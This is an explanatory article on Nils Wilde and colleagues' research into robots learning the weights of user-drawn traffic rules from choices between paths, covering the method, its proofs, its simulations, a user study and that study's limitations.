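# Nils Wilde's work on learning user preferences in robot motion planning through interaction

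## What problem was the 2018 paper meant to solve?

Robot motion planning is the part of robotics concerned with getting a robot from one place to another. A planner normally looks for the fastest route without collisions. People who share a building with the robot tend to want more than that, and preference learning is a group of methods for inferring what they want from their feedback. Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2018) combined the two in *Learning User Preferences in Robot Motion Planning Through Interaction*. In their method, a robot shows its user alternative routes, asks which is better, and learns from the answers how much each of the user's own traffic rules matters. The three worked at the University of Waterloo in Canada and presented the paper at the robotics conference ICRA in Brisbane in May 2018.

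The 2018 paper considers a factory where a robot carries material through space it shares with pedestrians and human-driven vehicles. Such robots were then new on the market. Automation World's *Self-Driving Vehicles Hit the Factory Floor* (2016) describes two models from Otto Motors, a division of Clearpath Robotics, the larger of which carries 1,500 kg. Traditional automated vehicles needed magnetic tape or beacons to navigate. An Otto vehicle instead maps the building with lasers while someone leads it around, and can then drive between any two points on the map. Customers can let the vehicle choose its route or make it more predictable by setting rules such as one-way zones, restricted zones and speed limits. In his doctoral thesis, *Specifying User Preferences for Autonomous Robots through Interactive Learning* (2020), Wilde thanks Ryan Gariepy of Clearpath for contributing to the research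 and for insights into the difficulties the company's robots faced in practice. Chapter 4 of the thesis is a version of the 2018 paper.

A robot that already avoids obstacles still needs rules, because a map of walls and shelves doesn't show which aisles belong to vehicles or where robot traffic is unwelcome. Wilde, Blidaru and colleagues (2020) make this point in *Improving user specifications for robot behavior through active preference learning*, the article that later took the method to human users. A robot that chooses its route freely can also look erratic to the people around it. An operator therefore draws rules on an on-screen map, such as roads with a set direction, areas to avoid and zones with a speed limit.

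The operator does not see how long the detours will be while drawing. An area to avoid may look small on the map but close off the only short route to the loading dock, making every trip there longer. Some evidence suggests that people are bad at noticing this. In *Assessing User Specifications for Robot Task Planning*, Blidaru, Smith and Kulić (2018) asked untrained people to write rules for a robot in a shared warehouse. The rules varied widely, and people generally had difficulty making them efficient and could not correctly judge how well they had done. The last finding is probably the most troublesome, since people who do not know their rules are inefficient have no reason to change them. The study appeared three months after the ICRA paper and supports its premise.

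Industry usually has trained staff design the rules. Wilde's stated aim, which has changed little through his career, is to let people without that training direct robots. According to Dalhousie University's *Dr. Nils Wilde*, he studied at the Technical University of Berlin, did his doctorate at Waterloo under Kulić and Smith from 2016 to 2020, and was a postdoctoral fellow at TU Delft in the Netherlands from 2021 to 2024. He is now an assistant professor of computer science at Dalhousie, in Halifax, Canada. His laboratory profile, *Nils Wilde*, still lists robots that learn from human input "to enable inexperienced users to efficiently deploy autonomous systems".

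### Routes, rules and weights

A planner usually represents the building as a graph that it can search. The graph's points are places where the robot can be, and its connections run between them. In Wilde's graphs, every connection has a direction and a travel time. Two connections may join the same pair of places to represent a stretch that the robot can drive at two different speeds. A path is a chain of connections, and its travel time is the sum of theirs. Finding the path with the shortest travel time is the shortest-path problem, which Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method from the 1950s, solves exactly.

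Traffic rules fit onto the same graph as extra charges on some of the connections. Wilde gives a small example with a start, a goal and seven places in between:

- The user marks an area to avoid between places 2 and 5, and the connections there get a charge in both directions.
- A one-way road between 5 and 8 puts a charge on travel from 5 to 8 and none on travel the other way.
- For a speed limit between 3 and 4 the planner keeps two connections in each direction. One takes the normal time and has a charge, while the other takes twice as long and is free of it.

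The robot can therefore break the speed limit, but it incurs a penalty for doing so. Below, a *constraint* is a traffic rule as represented in the planner, and a *specification* is the full set of constraints that one user has defined.

If the penalty for breaking a constraint is infinite, the constraint is *hard*, and the robot obeys it whatever the delay. Commercial systems offer rules of this sort. OTTO Motors, for example, explains that its robots treat an exclusion zone much like a wall. A *soft* constraint has a finite penalty, called its *weight*, and the robot may break it when doing so saves enough time. Wilde and his co-authors measure weights in units of time. If a short cut passes once through an area to avoid, and the weight is 30 seconds, the robot should take the short cut if it saves more than 30 seconds and go round if it saves less.

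The 2020 article exempts mandatory rules, such as those that follow from safety regulations, from this kind of trade-off. But an operator who has drawn fifteen rules on a map has not said which are mandatory or how firm the others are. In Wilde's account, the robot has to learn this from the user's answers.

Including preferences in the graph also makes planning slower. Robots often use A*, a faster relative of Dijkstra's algorithm that guides its search with an estimate of the remaining cost. This estimate must never be too high. The straight-line distance to the goal works for ordinary distances, but a safe estimate is hard to find once the costs include a user's preferences. If a connection's cost can fall to zero, the only safe estimate is zero, which makes A* the same as Dijkstra's algorithm. Wilde therefore uses Dijkstra's algorithm throughout the thesis.

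### Why choices and not numbers

Once the weights are known, the planner can add them to the travel times and compute a path as usual. Getting the weights by asking operators directly would mean posing a question like "how many seconds must the robot save before you would let it cross the packing area?" for each rule, and most operators have never thought in those terms.

People also have this difficulty outside factories, even with tasks they do well. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of highway driving, where a driver trades off a safe following distance against speed, distance from the curb, a slight preference for the middle lane and other factors. Abbeel and Ng could both drive competently, but neither believed he could write down the weights for driving well. They report that in practice engineers adjust such numbers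 by hand until the machine behaves as they want. A factory operator could in principle do the same, but would first have to notice that something was wrong.

Choosing between two finished routes asks for much less. The operator sees both on the map, with the time each takes and the rules each breaks, and picks one. There is no need to know what a weight is. The choice also does something for the operator that a form full of numbers would not. The abstract of *Learning User Preferences in Robot Motion Planning Through Interaction* gives, as the purpose of showing alternatives, to illustrate what the user's constraints do to performance. Someone who learns that a speed-limit zone adds two minutes to each delivery may decide that the zone was not so important. (The model itself treats the weights as fixed and merely hidden, so on paper the user is revealing a preference and not forming one.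 In a real session the two may be hard to tell apart.)

Another reason to ask users to choose between paths is that the robot does not need exact weights. If the planner returns the same route whether a user would accept a delay of 30 or 35 seconds to protect a certain area, the difference does not matter. A choice between two paths directly concerns the routes, which are what the user cares about.

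Wilde acknowledges that comparisons have a weakness, though. If the user dislikes both routes about equally, having to choose one can be frustrating and teaches the robot little. The user would convey more by pointing at the bad stretch or redrawing it.

### What others were doing

Methods for learning weights from people already existed in 2018. In most of them, the designer describes a robot's movement by a list of *features*, measurable properties such as speed or distance from an obstacle, and assumes that a person judges the movement by a weighted sum of these features. The weights are unknown, and the methods differ mainly in what the person has to do so that they can be learned.

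One family of methods learns from demonstrations. In their work on inverse reinforcement learning, Abbeel and Ng assume that an expert is trying to maximize a weighted sum of known features, and their algorithm searches for weights that would explain the expert's behavior. The algorithm may not find the expert's true weights, but they prove that the behavior it produces scores close to the expert's under those weights. In the factory, the operator would have to design whole routes, and an operator who misjudges detours when drawing rules could well make the same mistake here.

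Coactive learning requires less of the user, who only has to improve slightly on a movement the robot proposes. In *Learning Trajectory Preferences for Manipulators via Iterative Improvement*, Jain, Wojcik and colleagues (2013) applied it to a two-armed robot handling goods at a grocery checkout, where a knife should stay away from people and a vase should stay upright. The user either clicked on a better movement in a ranked list or pushed the arm to a better position at one point along the way. The robot used many of these small improvements to learn weights for features that the researchers had designed beforehand.

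In active preference learning, people only have to choose between options. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, showed people pairs of trajectories of a simulated car and asked which they preferred. The method is "active" because the system picks each pair to learn as much as possible from the answer. This is the method most similar to Wilde's, and Anca Dragan, the paper's second author, later served as external examiner of his thesis.

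The 2018 paper also draws on research outside preference learning, on repairing specifications that are too demanding for a robot. Wilde's review of the field includes Kris Hauser's 2014 work on cases where obstacles leave a robot no path. Hauser's method looks for the largest set of obstacles that can stay in place while still letting the robot through. The factory operator has a milder problem, since a path that obeys every rule exists but is slow. Logic cannot determine which rule to relax in that case, so someone has to ask the operator.

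### Features that the user draws

Wilde, Kulić and Smith differed from the other preference learners in where their features came from. Sadigh and her colleagues used five features, all chosen in advance and the same for everyone. Wilde and colleagues describe such features as centered on the robot. In the 2018 paper, the features are travel time and violations of the rules that the user has drawn. One operator may draw four rules and another thirty. "Feature 3" may be a road past the loading dock for the first and a quiet zone by the break room for the second, so a weight learned from one operator doesn't apply to the other.

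This spares the designer from guessing what people will care about, as a fixed list requires. It also divides the work sensibly, since the operator specifies where each rule applies, which is easy, and the robot works out the rest by asking.

The weights are a larger problem. Each constraint adds an unknown weight, and specifications in Wilde's later simulations had 26 and 52 constraints. Textbook methods for learning from comparisons start with a list of candidate answers and remove those that contradict what the person has said. Here the candidates are the possible routes through the building, and nobody can supply that list, because no efficient method is known even for counting the paths between two points of a graph.

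Rules that a user has drawn contain information that a list of abstract features lacks. A user who draws an area to avoid wants the robot to stay out of it, so the robot can assume that a violation counts against a path. It can also assume that the user would like the job done quickly. It therefore has a sensible first route, which obeys every rule, and a reason to offer faster alternatives that break one or two.

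The drawn rules also limit what the robot can learn. Suppose an operator rejects a route because it passes a colleague's desk, but has drawn no rule there. The 2018 model cannot represent that reason, because it assumes that every answer follows from travel time and the drawn rules alone. The robot would therefore attribute the rejection to one of those and adjust its estimate of the wrong weight. Wilde gives such cases as one motive for the later versions of the method, which allow for answers that do not fit the model.

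## How does the robot learn from choices between paths?

The method rests on a formula for what a path costs the user. Call the path P, its travel time t(P), and the list of hidden weights w. For each constraint, the planner counts how many of the path's connections violate it, and φ(P) is the list of these counts. The cost is

c(P, w) = t(P) + φ(P)·w

where the dot means that each count is multiplied by its weight and the results are added up. Wilde assumes that the user always prefers the path with the lower cost. The robot can read t and φ off the map for any path, so only w is unknown.

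The penalty applies once per violating connection. If an area to avoid has a weight of 30 seconds and a shortcut uses four connections inside it, the shortcut's penalty is 120 seconds. Driving a long way through the area is therefore penalized more than crossing it briefly, which seems right for an area full of pedestrians. The penalty for a given drive also depends on how finely the map is divided, since splitting each connection in two would double it. That doesn't matter while the map stays fixed, but the learned weights couldn't be copied onto a finer map. Where two constraints overlap, both penalties apply.

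In the 2018 model, weights are never negative, so a constraint can only make a path less attractive. The 2020 article by Wilde and colleagues adds rewards. In that model, a one-way road has two constraints, a reward for following it and a penalty for driving against it, and a two-way road has four. The reward for each connection must be less than the travel time of the road's shortest connection. Otherwise the robot could lower its cost by driving in circles.

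### Two answers, worked through

One of Wilde's examples has two areas to avoid and three paths. Suppose these are the only paths and the user's hidden weights are 0.5 and 3.

| Path | Travel time | Constraints violated | Cost | Cost to this user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P₀ | 8 | none | 8 | 8 |
| P₁ | 4 | both, once each | 4 + w₁ + w₂ | 7.5 |
| P₂ | 6 | the first, once | 6 + w₁ | 6.5 |

P₂ is the best path for this user, but the robot hasn't learned that yet. It starts with P₀, which obeys every rule. It also needs an upper limit for the weights, which it can get from P₀. If a single violation had a weight of 8, every path with a violation would have a higher cost than P₀. The robot can therefore assume that both weights lie between 0 and 8, and the possible combinations form a square. This square is the first *feasible set*, the set of all weights consistent with the user's answers so far.

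The robot shows P₀ and P₁, and the user picks P₁. Under the model, this means that 4 + w₁ + w₂ is at most 8, so

w₁ + w₂ ≤ 4.

This inequality cuts off a corner of the square and leaves a triangle with one eighth of the area. Next the robot shows P₁ and P₂, and the user picks P₂. So 6 + w₁ is at most 4 + w₁ + w₂. The first weight cancels, because both paths violate the first constraint and the choice contains no information about it. What remains is

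w₂ ≥ 2.

If the two weights add up to at most 4, and the second is at least 2, then the first is at most 2. P₂'s cost is therefore at most 8, no more than P₀'s, so the robot can stop without having compared the two paths. It still has not determined whether the weights are, for example, (0.5, 3) or (1.5, 2.2), but P₂ is the best path in either case.

The same thing happens with any number of constraints. If the user prefers P to Q, then

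(φ(P) − φ(Q))·w ≤ t(Q) − t(P).

Everything here except w is a known number, so each answer gives one linear inequality. The inequality divides the space of possible weights along a flat boundary, which is a straight line when there are only two weights. If the user rates the paths as equal, the true weights lie on that boundary. For a strict preference, Wilde adds a small margin to the inequality to exclude ties. An operator can also add prior knowledge in the same form, provided it is linear. For example, an operator who is sure that one area matters at least twice as much as another could add that inequality before answering any questions.

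### What happens in a session

The 2018 algorithm goes through the following steps:

1. Set every weight to its upper limit and compute the initial path, which becomes the current path.
2. Look for weights in the feasible set that lead to a path with a new combination of travel time and violations.
3. Show that path beside the current one and ask which the user prefers.
4. Add the inequality that follows from the user's answer. The preferred path becomes the current path.
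5. Repeat until the search finds no new path or the allowed number of questions runs out.

The algorithm can also show several new paths at once and ask the user to rank them. Wilde and his co-authors tested it with one new path at a time because, according to the 2020 article, choosing among many alternatives is more demanding.

The robot can drive the current path before the questions are finished, because that path either obeys every rule or is one the user has chosen over the alternatives. Wilde calls this having the user "on the loop". The operator can answer a question between other jobs, and each answer may improve a robot that is already making deliveries. The questions may continue after the robot has found the best path, because it can't recognize that path until it has ruled out the others.

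### Why the questions come to an end

The process finishes even though there are infinitely many possible weights, because many weights lead to the same result. Wilde calls two sets of weights equivalent if the planner's best paths for them have the same travel time and the same violations. The paths may run along different aisles, but under the model every user finds them equally good. An *equivalence region* is a set of weights that are all equivalent.

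In the example, the square contains three such regions. P₂ is best where w₁ is at most 2 and w₂ is at least 2. P₁ is best where w₂ is at most 2 and the weights add up to at most 4. P₀ is best in the rest, about 72% of the square. The regions meet at the point (2, 2), where all three paths have a cost of 8.

Equivalence regions are convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points in a region stays inside it. The region for a path P contains the weights for which P's cost is no higher than any other path's. Each comparison with another path is a linear inequality, which keeps only the weights on one side of a flat boundary. The weights that satisfy all of these inequalities form a convex set.

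This gives the robot a test for when to stop. The feasible set is also convex, and all of it lies between its corners. If every corner belongs to the same equivalence region, so does the whole feasible set, including the true weights, and that region's path is the best one. But the number of corners can grow exponentially with the number of answers, so checking them all is impractical, and Wilde approximates the test.

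In *Learning User Preferences in Robot Motion Planning Through Interaction*, Wilde, Kulić and Smith prove that with enough interaction the algorithm finds a user-optimal path. Suppose the user prefers path P to path Q. Then Q costs more than P under the user's true weights. Throughout Q's equivalence region, however, Q costs no more than any other path, so the true weights lie outside that region and the robot can discard it. Each strict preference therefore removes at least one region. A tie removes none, but it confines the weights to a cut, which has one dimension fewer. Since the graph has finitely many paths, and so finitely many regions, and the weights have finitely many dimensions, eventually either only the user's own region is left or the ties have fixed the weights exactly.

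However, "enough interaction" can in the worst case mean as many questions as there are paths, and the number of paths can grow exponentially with the size of the graph. A street grid of ten by ten blocks has 184,756 routes that connect opposite corners without doubling back. The proof therefore guarantees that the method is sound, but gives little indication of whether an operator would have the patience to use it.

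In practice, the robot needs far fewer questions than in the worst case. Most routes through a building are not the best under any choice of weights, a rule about a distant part of the factory adds no regions for this delivery, and one answer can remove several regions at once. In Wilde's simulations, the robot asked an average of twelve or fewer questions.

### Two ways to find the next path

The proof holds for any search method that keeps returning feasible weights not equivalent to earlier ones until none remain, and Wilde offers two such methods.

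The simpler one starts from the weights of the current path and moves along the edges of the feasible set from corner to corner. At each corner it computes the best path and checks whether that path's time and violations are new. If they are not, it moves to a neighboring corner. Each move takes little computation and resembles a step of the simplex algorithm, a standard method for optimization under linear inequalities. But the search doesn't take into account what the weights mean. If the user has drawn ten rules that are irrelevant to this delivery, it may try many corners that differ only in those ten weights and all produce the same route.

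The other method begins with the feasible weights, those the answers still allow, that have the smallest sum. Low weights penalize violations lightly, so the resulting path tends to be fast. If that path is not new, the method takes each constraint the path violates in turn and looks for feasible weights that penalize violating it heavily and violating the other constraints lightly. If that fails too, it falls back on the corner search.

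In the example, the smallest weights are (0, 0), for which P₁ is best, so the robot asks about P₁ first. After the user accepts it, (0, 0) is still feasible and gives P₁ again. P₁ violates both constraints. Raising the weight on the first constraint leads to (4, 0), where P₀ and P₁ tie, so the robot finds no new path. Raising the weight on the second leads to (0, 4), where P₂ is best, so the robot asks about P₂ next.

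Starting with the smallest weights did better in simulation, and Wilde and his co-authors chose it for their study with people. But the early proposals tend to break several rules at once. For example, a user with weights (0.5, 6) would reject P₁, which has a cost of 10.5 for them, even though they would let the robot break only the first rule. From the rejection, the robot learns only that the two weights add up to at least 4. It can't tell which rule was the problem until it has asked about P₂.

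Both methods also stop the corner search after a set number of steps, but the proof strictly holds only without that limit. With the limit, the robot may stop asking questions when there is still a better path it hasn't found.

A subtler limitation is that the robot searches over weights, so it only considers paths that are best for some choice of weights. Suppose there is one rule and three routes: one takes 10 minutes with no violations, another takes 8 minutes with one, and the last takes 4 minutes with two. The middle route looks like a reasonable compromise. But it scores at least as well as the lawful route only if the weight on violations is 2 or less, and at least as well as the fast route only if the weight is 4 or more. No weight meets both conditions, so the robot will never show the user the middle route.

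Wilde later made this criticism of weighted sums in general. In *Scalarizing Multi-Objective Robot Planning Problems using Weighted Maximization* (2023), Wilde, Smith and Alonso-Mora propose judging a path mainly by its largest weighted item. If a violation has a weight of 8 and a minute a weight of 1, the three routes score 10, 8 and 16, and the compromise is best. Under this rule, any path that cannot be improved in one respect without getting worse in another is the best for some choice of weights. But finding the best path on a graph becomes NP-hard, so no efficient exact method is known, whereas Dijkstra's algorithm handles sums easily.

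### When an answer is wrong

The 2018 algorithm treats every answer as certain. Suppose the user with weights (0.5, 3) picks P₁ in the second question, perhaps because they misread the map. The robot infers that w₂ is at most 2. The true value is 3, so the true weights are no longer in the feasible set, and later answers can only shrink that set. P₁ is the best path for all the remaining weights, so learning ends with P₁, which has a cost of 7.5 for this user, about 15% more than the best path's cost of 6.5.

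A wrong answer can rule out the user's true weights and still let the robot learn the best path, as long as some other weights for which that path is best remain. Suppose the same user had wrongly kept P₀ in the first question. The robot would have concluded that the weights add up to at least 4, which excludes the true weights, since they add up to 3.5. But the robot would then have shown P₀ and P₂, the user would have picked P₂, and learning would have ended on the right path.

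In *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove that in any method that learns by cutting away possibilities, a single false answer permanently excludes the true parameters. They instead collect answers in batches and keep any candidate that agrees with enough of the answers in each batch. In the example, suppose the robot had asked about all three pairs and the user had been wrong only about P₁ and P₂. The weights (0.5, 3) agree with two of the three answers, so a rule that tolerates one error per batch would keep them. Each batch cuts away less, however, so the robot probably needs to ask more questions. The gain can be large when errors are common. In a simulated walking task with 30% of the answers reversed, their method scored 417 and an established method scored 277.

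The 2018 robot also cannot detect a mistaken answer. It shows a new path only if some feasible weights make that path the best, and the weights behind the current path always remain feasible too. Some weights therefore fit whichever path the user picks, so answers about a single delivery can never contradict each other under the model. Contradictions can appear only when the robot combines answers about several deliveries. In the later study with people, Wilde and colleagues found contradictions for 4 of 31 participants. More participants may well have given at least one inaccurate answer, since many errors lead to no contradiction.

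In *Bayesian Active Learning for Collaborative Task Specification Using Equivalence Regions*, Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2019) dropped the 2018 model's assumption that users always answer correctly. Their new model reduces to the 2018 one when user accuracy is set to 100%.

### Every rule has a price

Since all the weights are finite, the robot will break any rule if doing so saves enough time. An operator may want this for a rule about orderly traffic, but not for one that keeps robots away from a walkway.

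The starting weights give some protection. In the 2020 version, the upper limit for a penalty is the total travel time of all connections on the map, which is longer than any detour. The robot will therefore take any available detour rather than break a rule that the user has never relaxed. Accepting a path that breaks the rule can weaken this protection. In the example, choosing P₁ over P₀ caps both weights at 4. If the second area contains the walkway, the penalty for crossing it is now at most 4, even if the user accepted P₁ by mistake or because they were thinking of a quiet night shift. Because the 2020 version applies the same weights to every delivery, the robot may then cross the walkway on a different delivery, along a route that the user has never seen, if doing so shortens the travel time by more than 4.

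Other researchers have designed preference learning so that this can't happen. *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic* (Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay, 2025) describes the task in a formal language that scores each requirement, positive if the robot meets it and negative if it doesn't. When all requirements must hold, the overall score is the smallest of the weighted scores. The weights are always positive, so they can change the size of a score but not its sign. A path that enters a forbidden region therefore scores below zero, and a path that meets every requirement scores above zero, whatever the user answered. In a small navigation task, reversing a single preference changed the robot's route, but no set of preferences could make an unsafe route score higher than a safe one.

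Karagulle and colleagues acknowledge that someone with expertise has to write the requirements in temporal logic. The factory operator Wilde has in mind doesn't have that expertise.

*Rulebooks* rank rules by priority. Muhammetkulyyev, Salzman and Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Approximate Multi-Objective Search Under Rulebooks*, apply them to path search on graphs like Wilde's. Under a rulebook, only an improvement on a higher-ranked rule can make up for a worse violation of a lower one, so saving time never justifies breaking a rule that ranks above travel time. Weighted sums, according to *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026), correspond to giving every rule the same rank. If the walkway rule ranked highest in the example, P₁ would be eliminated. P₀ and P₂ would both remain if travel time and the other rule were not ranked relative to each other, and the robot could then ask the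 user to choose. This search is much harder than finding one shortest path because the number of remaining paths can grow exponentially, so Muhammetkulyyev and colleagues compute an approximate selection of them.

Wilde's planner could keep some rules as hard constraints and learn weights only for the rest. But the operator would have to specify the hard rules in advance, because the planner cannot learn which rules are hard from choices between routes. A user who rejects a shortcut that saves two minutes shows only that the rules it breaks are together worth at least two minutes to them, and they might still have accepted a shortcut that saved ten.

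## What did the tests show, with simulated users and with people?

In the 2018 paper, Wilde, Kulić and Smith tested the method only on simulated users. Wilde reports the results in his thesis. He laid a regular grid over the floor plan of a real industrial facility to get a graph with 3,646 places and 12,456 connections. The simulated user was a program with hidden weights that always chose the path with the lower cost, so it met the method's assumptions by design. The simulations can therefore show how quickly the robot finds a good path among a huge number of candidates, but not whether people judge paths this way.

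Wilde scored each path by its *path error*, the difference between its cost to the user and the best path's cost, divided by the best path's cost. In the earlier example, P₁'s path error is about 0.15. He compared the learned paths with the initial path, which a robot would follow if the user answered no questions. Each session had at most 30 questions.

The first experiment had three simulated users. A "low-trust" user had 20 constraints with a wide range of weights, a "moderate" user had 10 with moderate or high weights, and a "high-trust" user had 4, all with high weights. The robot ran out of new paths after five to eight questions with each user. The low-trust user gained by far the most. Wilde reports that this user's best path outperformed the initial path by more than 80%. The high-trust user rarely accepted a constraint violation, and the initial path was usually the best one.

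In the second experiment, Wilde drew the weights at random, up to a limit of 0.5%, 5% or 50% of the initial path's travel time. If a delivery takes 200 seconds with every rule obeyed, one violation is as bad for the user as at most 1, 10 or 100 seconds of extra travel. The table shows how much the final path improved on the initial one, with the number of questions in brackets.

| Constraints | Limit 0.5% | Limit 5% | Limit 50% |
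|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 24.9% (7) | 22.3% (9) | 8.1% (4) |
| 10 | 27.6% (6) | 26.1% (9) | 9.7% (12) |
| 20 | 38.1% (11) | 33.5% (11) | 15.4% (11) |

The gains were largest for users who cared least about their rules. Going from 5 to 20 constraints never tripled the number of questions, which is encouraging given how bad the worst case is. The final path was better than the initial path in 57.4% of the trials. In the others, the simulated user answered several questions but the path stayed the same.

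With the lowest limit on the weights, the robot needed only one or two questions to get within 10% of the best path. With the middle limit, it needed eight or nine, which was most of the session. Starting the search from the smallest weights helped mainly at the beginning. After two questions, that method was ahead of the plain corner search in 27% of the trials and behind in 10%, but by the ninth question the two were level in every trial.

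The robot was also slow, taking an average of 22 to 54 seconds to find each new path. In the slowest setting, with eleven questions, the user would have waited about ten minutes. That may be fine for an operator who answers between other jobs, but it is tedious for someone waiting at the screen.

### Learning about several deliveries at once

Wilde acknowledges in the thesis that the simulated users, whether hand-made or random, may not resemble real ones. Before trying the method on people, Wilde and colleagues extended it from one delivery task to many, since a factory robot rarely drives the same route all day. Each task keeps its own current path, but all tasks share one set of weights, so an answer about one task also affects how the robot plans the others, which the article calls passive learning.

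The robot now has to decide which task to ask about as well as which path to show. For each task, it finds an alternative path and works out how much time that path would save over the current one. It then asks about the task with the largest saving. Doing this for every task takes too long, so in the study the robot considered only five randomly chosen tasks each time. The paths offered tend to be very different in the first few questions and become more similar in later ones.

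Learning a user's preferences doesn't guarantee faster deliveries. The 2020 model rewards the robot for using roads, so a user may accept a longer path that cuts through an area to avoid but otherwise stays on a road. Passive learning can also lengthen a trip that the user was never asked about. Neither effect is likely to be common when the robot picks its questions by time saved.

### The study with people

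Wilde and Alexandru Blidaru, then a master's student at Waterloo, ran the study. In *Assessing user specifications of robot behaviour for material transport tasks*, Blidaru describes it as the larger of two studies, run after a pilot that led to changes in the measures. OTTO Motors partly funded the research.

The 31 participants were recruited through mailing lists. Twenty-four belonged to Waterloo's engineering faculty, and 10 had used the system once before, for example in the pilot phase. Each session lasted about an hour. After a video and some practice on a smaller map, participants saw a simulated facility based on a real one, with loading docks, storage, an assembly line, break rooms and areas with many pedestrians. They drew whatever traffic rules they thought appropriate. They were told that the rules were a way to guide the robot and that it could also drive without any.

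Participants drew between 10 and 38 rules, 21 on average. Nobody resembled the simulated high-trust user, who had four constraints. Wilde and colleagues found a continuous range of users rather than three types.

Participants then answered up to 20 questions. Each question showed the map with two paths between the same start and goal, and a menu gave each path's duration and the rules it broke. When the participant selected a path, the interface colored it and outlined the areas whose rules it violated. The list of broken rules covered only penalties, so the interface did not show a violation when a path ignored a road the participant had drawn, although the model accounted for the lost reward.

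Of the 31 participants, 30 accepted at least one alternative path. On average, people chose the alternative in 44% of the questions and preferred some alternative to the initial path in 62% of the tasks they saw. People with more rules tended to accept alternatives in more of their tasks (the rank correlation was 0.51 for the number of rules and 0.60 for the number of constraints).

The researchers measured the effect on deliveries with the *task time ratio*, which is the average duration of the robot's paths under a participant's specification divided by the average duration with no rules. The mean ratio fell 14%, from 1.81 before the questions to 1.55 after them. The participants' rules had made trips 81% longer, and the questions removed about a third of that delay. Over all pairs of places on the map, including corners that no delivery passes through, the ratio fell about 12%.

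The true drop may be larger, because the researchers assumed that participants cared about their rules as much as their answers allowed. After 20 questions, many combinations of weights usually still fit the answers, and the researchers planned the final paths with the highest of them.

### How far the results can be trusted

The study has no comparison group. It compares each participant's specification before and after the questions. The robot starts with the highest possible penalties, so answers can only lower them, and it asks first about the alternatives that save the most time. The procedure itself therefore makes shorter trips almost inevitable once people accept some of these alternatives.

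A participant who clicked at random would have accepted about half of the alternatives, and over 20 questions would almost certainly have accepted at least one. Their time ratio would probably have fallen too. There is little reason to think that the participants did this, and random clicking would not easily explain the link between acceptance and the number of rules. But the headline figures alone don't rule it out, so they are weak evidence that the robot learned what people wanted.

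The study collected data that could have helped. Participants rated how acceptable both paths were at every question, but the article does not report the ratings. At the end of the session, they steered the robot by remote control and were free to follow or break their own rules. Comparing these drives with the learned weights would have been a fairly direct test of the model, but the article doesn't report such a comparison either.

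Wilde and colleagues conclude from the acceptances that users are unaware of how their rules affect performance. That is plausible, and it fits the pilot's finding that people judge their own rules poorly. But participants could not mark a rule as firm or loose in the interface, so some may have known that a rule would cause detours and not meant it strictly. The method would be useful to them too, though for a different reason. The factory was also imaginary, and it is easier to let a robot through a pedestrian area to save 40 seconds when none of your colleagues walk there.

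The article's claim that people whose rules caused the longest delays benefited most is based on a correlation of −0.88 between the initial time ratio and the change in it. However, the change is the final ratio minus the initial one, so the initial ratio is part of both quantities. The standard deviation of the ratio fell from 0.43 before the questions to 0.22 after them, which makes a strong negative correlation unavoidable. It would be −0.89 if the initial and final ratios were uncorrelated, −0.86 if their correlation were 0.5, and −0.89 again if it were 0.8. The reported value therefore adds almost nothing to the finding that the spread shrank. That finding is statistically significant and interesting in itself, since it means that different people's rules ended up with more similar effects on travel time.

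Shorter trips also came at a price. People draw rules partly to make a robot predictable, and the researchers measured this with an *entropy ratio*. At each place on the map, they gave every neighboring place a probability proportional to one divided by the cost of going there, and computed the entropy of these probabilities. Four neighbors with equal costs give 2 bits. If a rule makes one of them ten times as costly, the figure drops to about 1.74. The entropy ratio is the sum over the whole map with the rules, divided by the sum without them, and a lower ratio means more constrained movement. It rose from 0.881 to 0.914, so the questions undid more than a quarter of the restriction that the rules had created. Wilde and colleagues acknowledge that this may not always be desirable. (The measure describes the map and not anyone's impression of the robot, so it's unclear whether a pedestrian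 would notice.)

Participants' opinions of the system were decent. On the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire scored up to 100, the mean was 69 and the median 75, with two very low scores accounting for most of the difference. The article cites an average of 75 for graphical interfaces. Participants also rated how well they had specified the robot's behavior. The average stayed between 7.5 and 7.9 out of 10 throughout the session, which is a little surprising given that they saw 20 demonstrations of their rules' drawbacks. After the questions, people with many constraints rated themselves lower than people with few, which the researchers take as a sign that the questions had made them more aware of those drawbacks. The article doesn't report whether this correlation existed before the questions, so the same people may have been more critical from the start.

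The returning participants' initial rules varied less in their effect on travel time than the newcomers' did, and they gained less from the questions. Perhaps a single earlier session had taught them to draw better rules. If so, some of the benefit might come from just seeing the robot's paths, without any learning of weights. This is a guess, since there were only ten returning participants and they may have differed from the newcomers in other ways. A comparison group that could look at the paths and redraw its rules would have tested this.

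### What the participants complained about

Almost half of the participants said they wanted to change their rules during the questions. The article suggests showing users the robot's behavior while they are still drawing.

Others were frustrated at having to choose the less bad of two paths. Some had rejected a path because it broke both a minor and a major rule, but would have accepted one that broke only the minor rule. This is the weakness of starting with the smallest weights.

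Wilde responded to the frustration by letting users fix the path themselves. In *Learning User Preferences from Corrections on State Lattices* (2020), by Wilde, Kulić and Smith, the robot shows a single path, and the user corrects it by setting points it should pass through or by drawing a different stretch. Instead of rules that users draw beforehand, the map has a grid of small cells, each with its own hidden weight. A weight of 1 is neutral, a higher weight means the user would rather keep the robot out, and a lower one means the robot is welcome there. Other weights apply to types of movement anywhere on the map, such as left turns, which some users may dislike.

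The robot assumes only that the corrected path is better than the one it showed, and not that it is the best possible. As with choices between paths, this gives one linear inequality for the weights. But a few corrections say very little about thousands of cells. If the robot raised the weights only where its path had gone, it might next propose a path one cell to the side. Among all weights that fit the corrections, it therefore picks those that minimize

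λ Σ(wᵢ − wⱼ)² + (1 − λ) Σ(wᵢ − 1)²

plus a similar term that keeps the movement weights close to 1. The first sum runs over neighboring cells and favors similar weights for them, so that one correction affects a whole area. The second keeps weights near neutral unless there is a reason to move them. The number λ sets the balance.

The tests again used simulated users, on a map of the Waterloo campus with 2,752 cells. With λ at 0.5, the median path error after 20 corrections was 0.07 on deliveries the robot had not practiced. The error was 0.41 for a naive method that doubled the weights of cells the user had avoided and halved those of cells the user had added. With λ at 0.99, the robot treated neighboring cells too much alike, so it overestimated the size of the areas users cared about and did worse.

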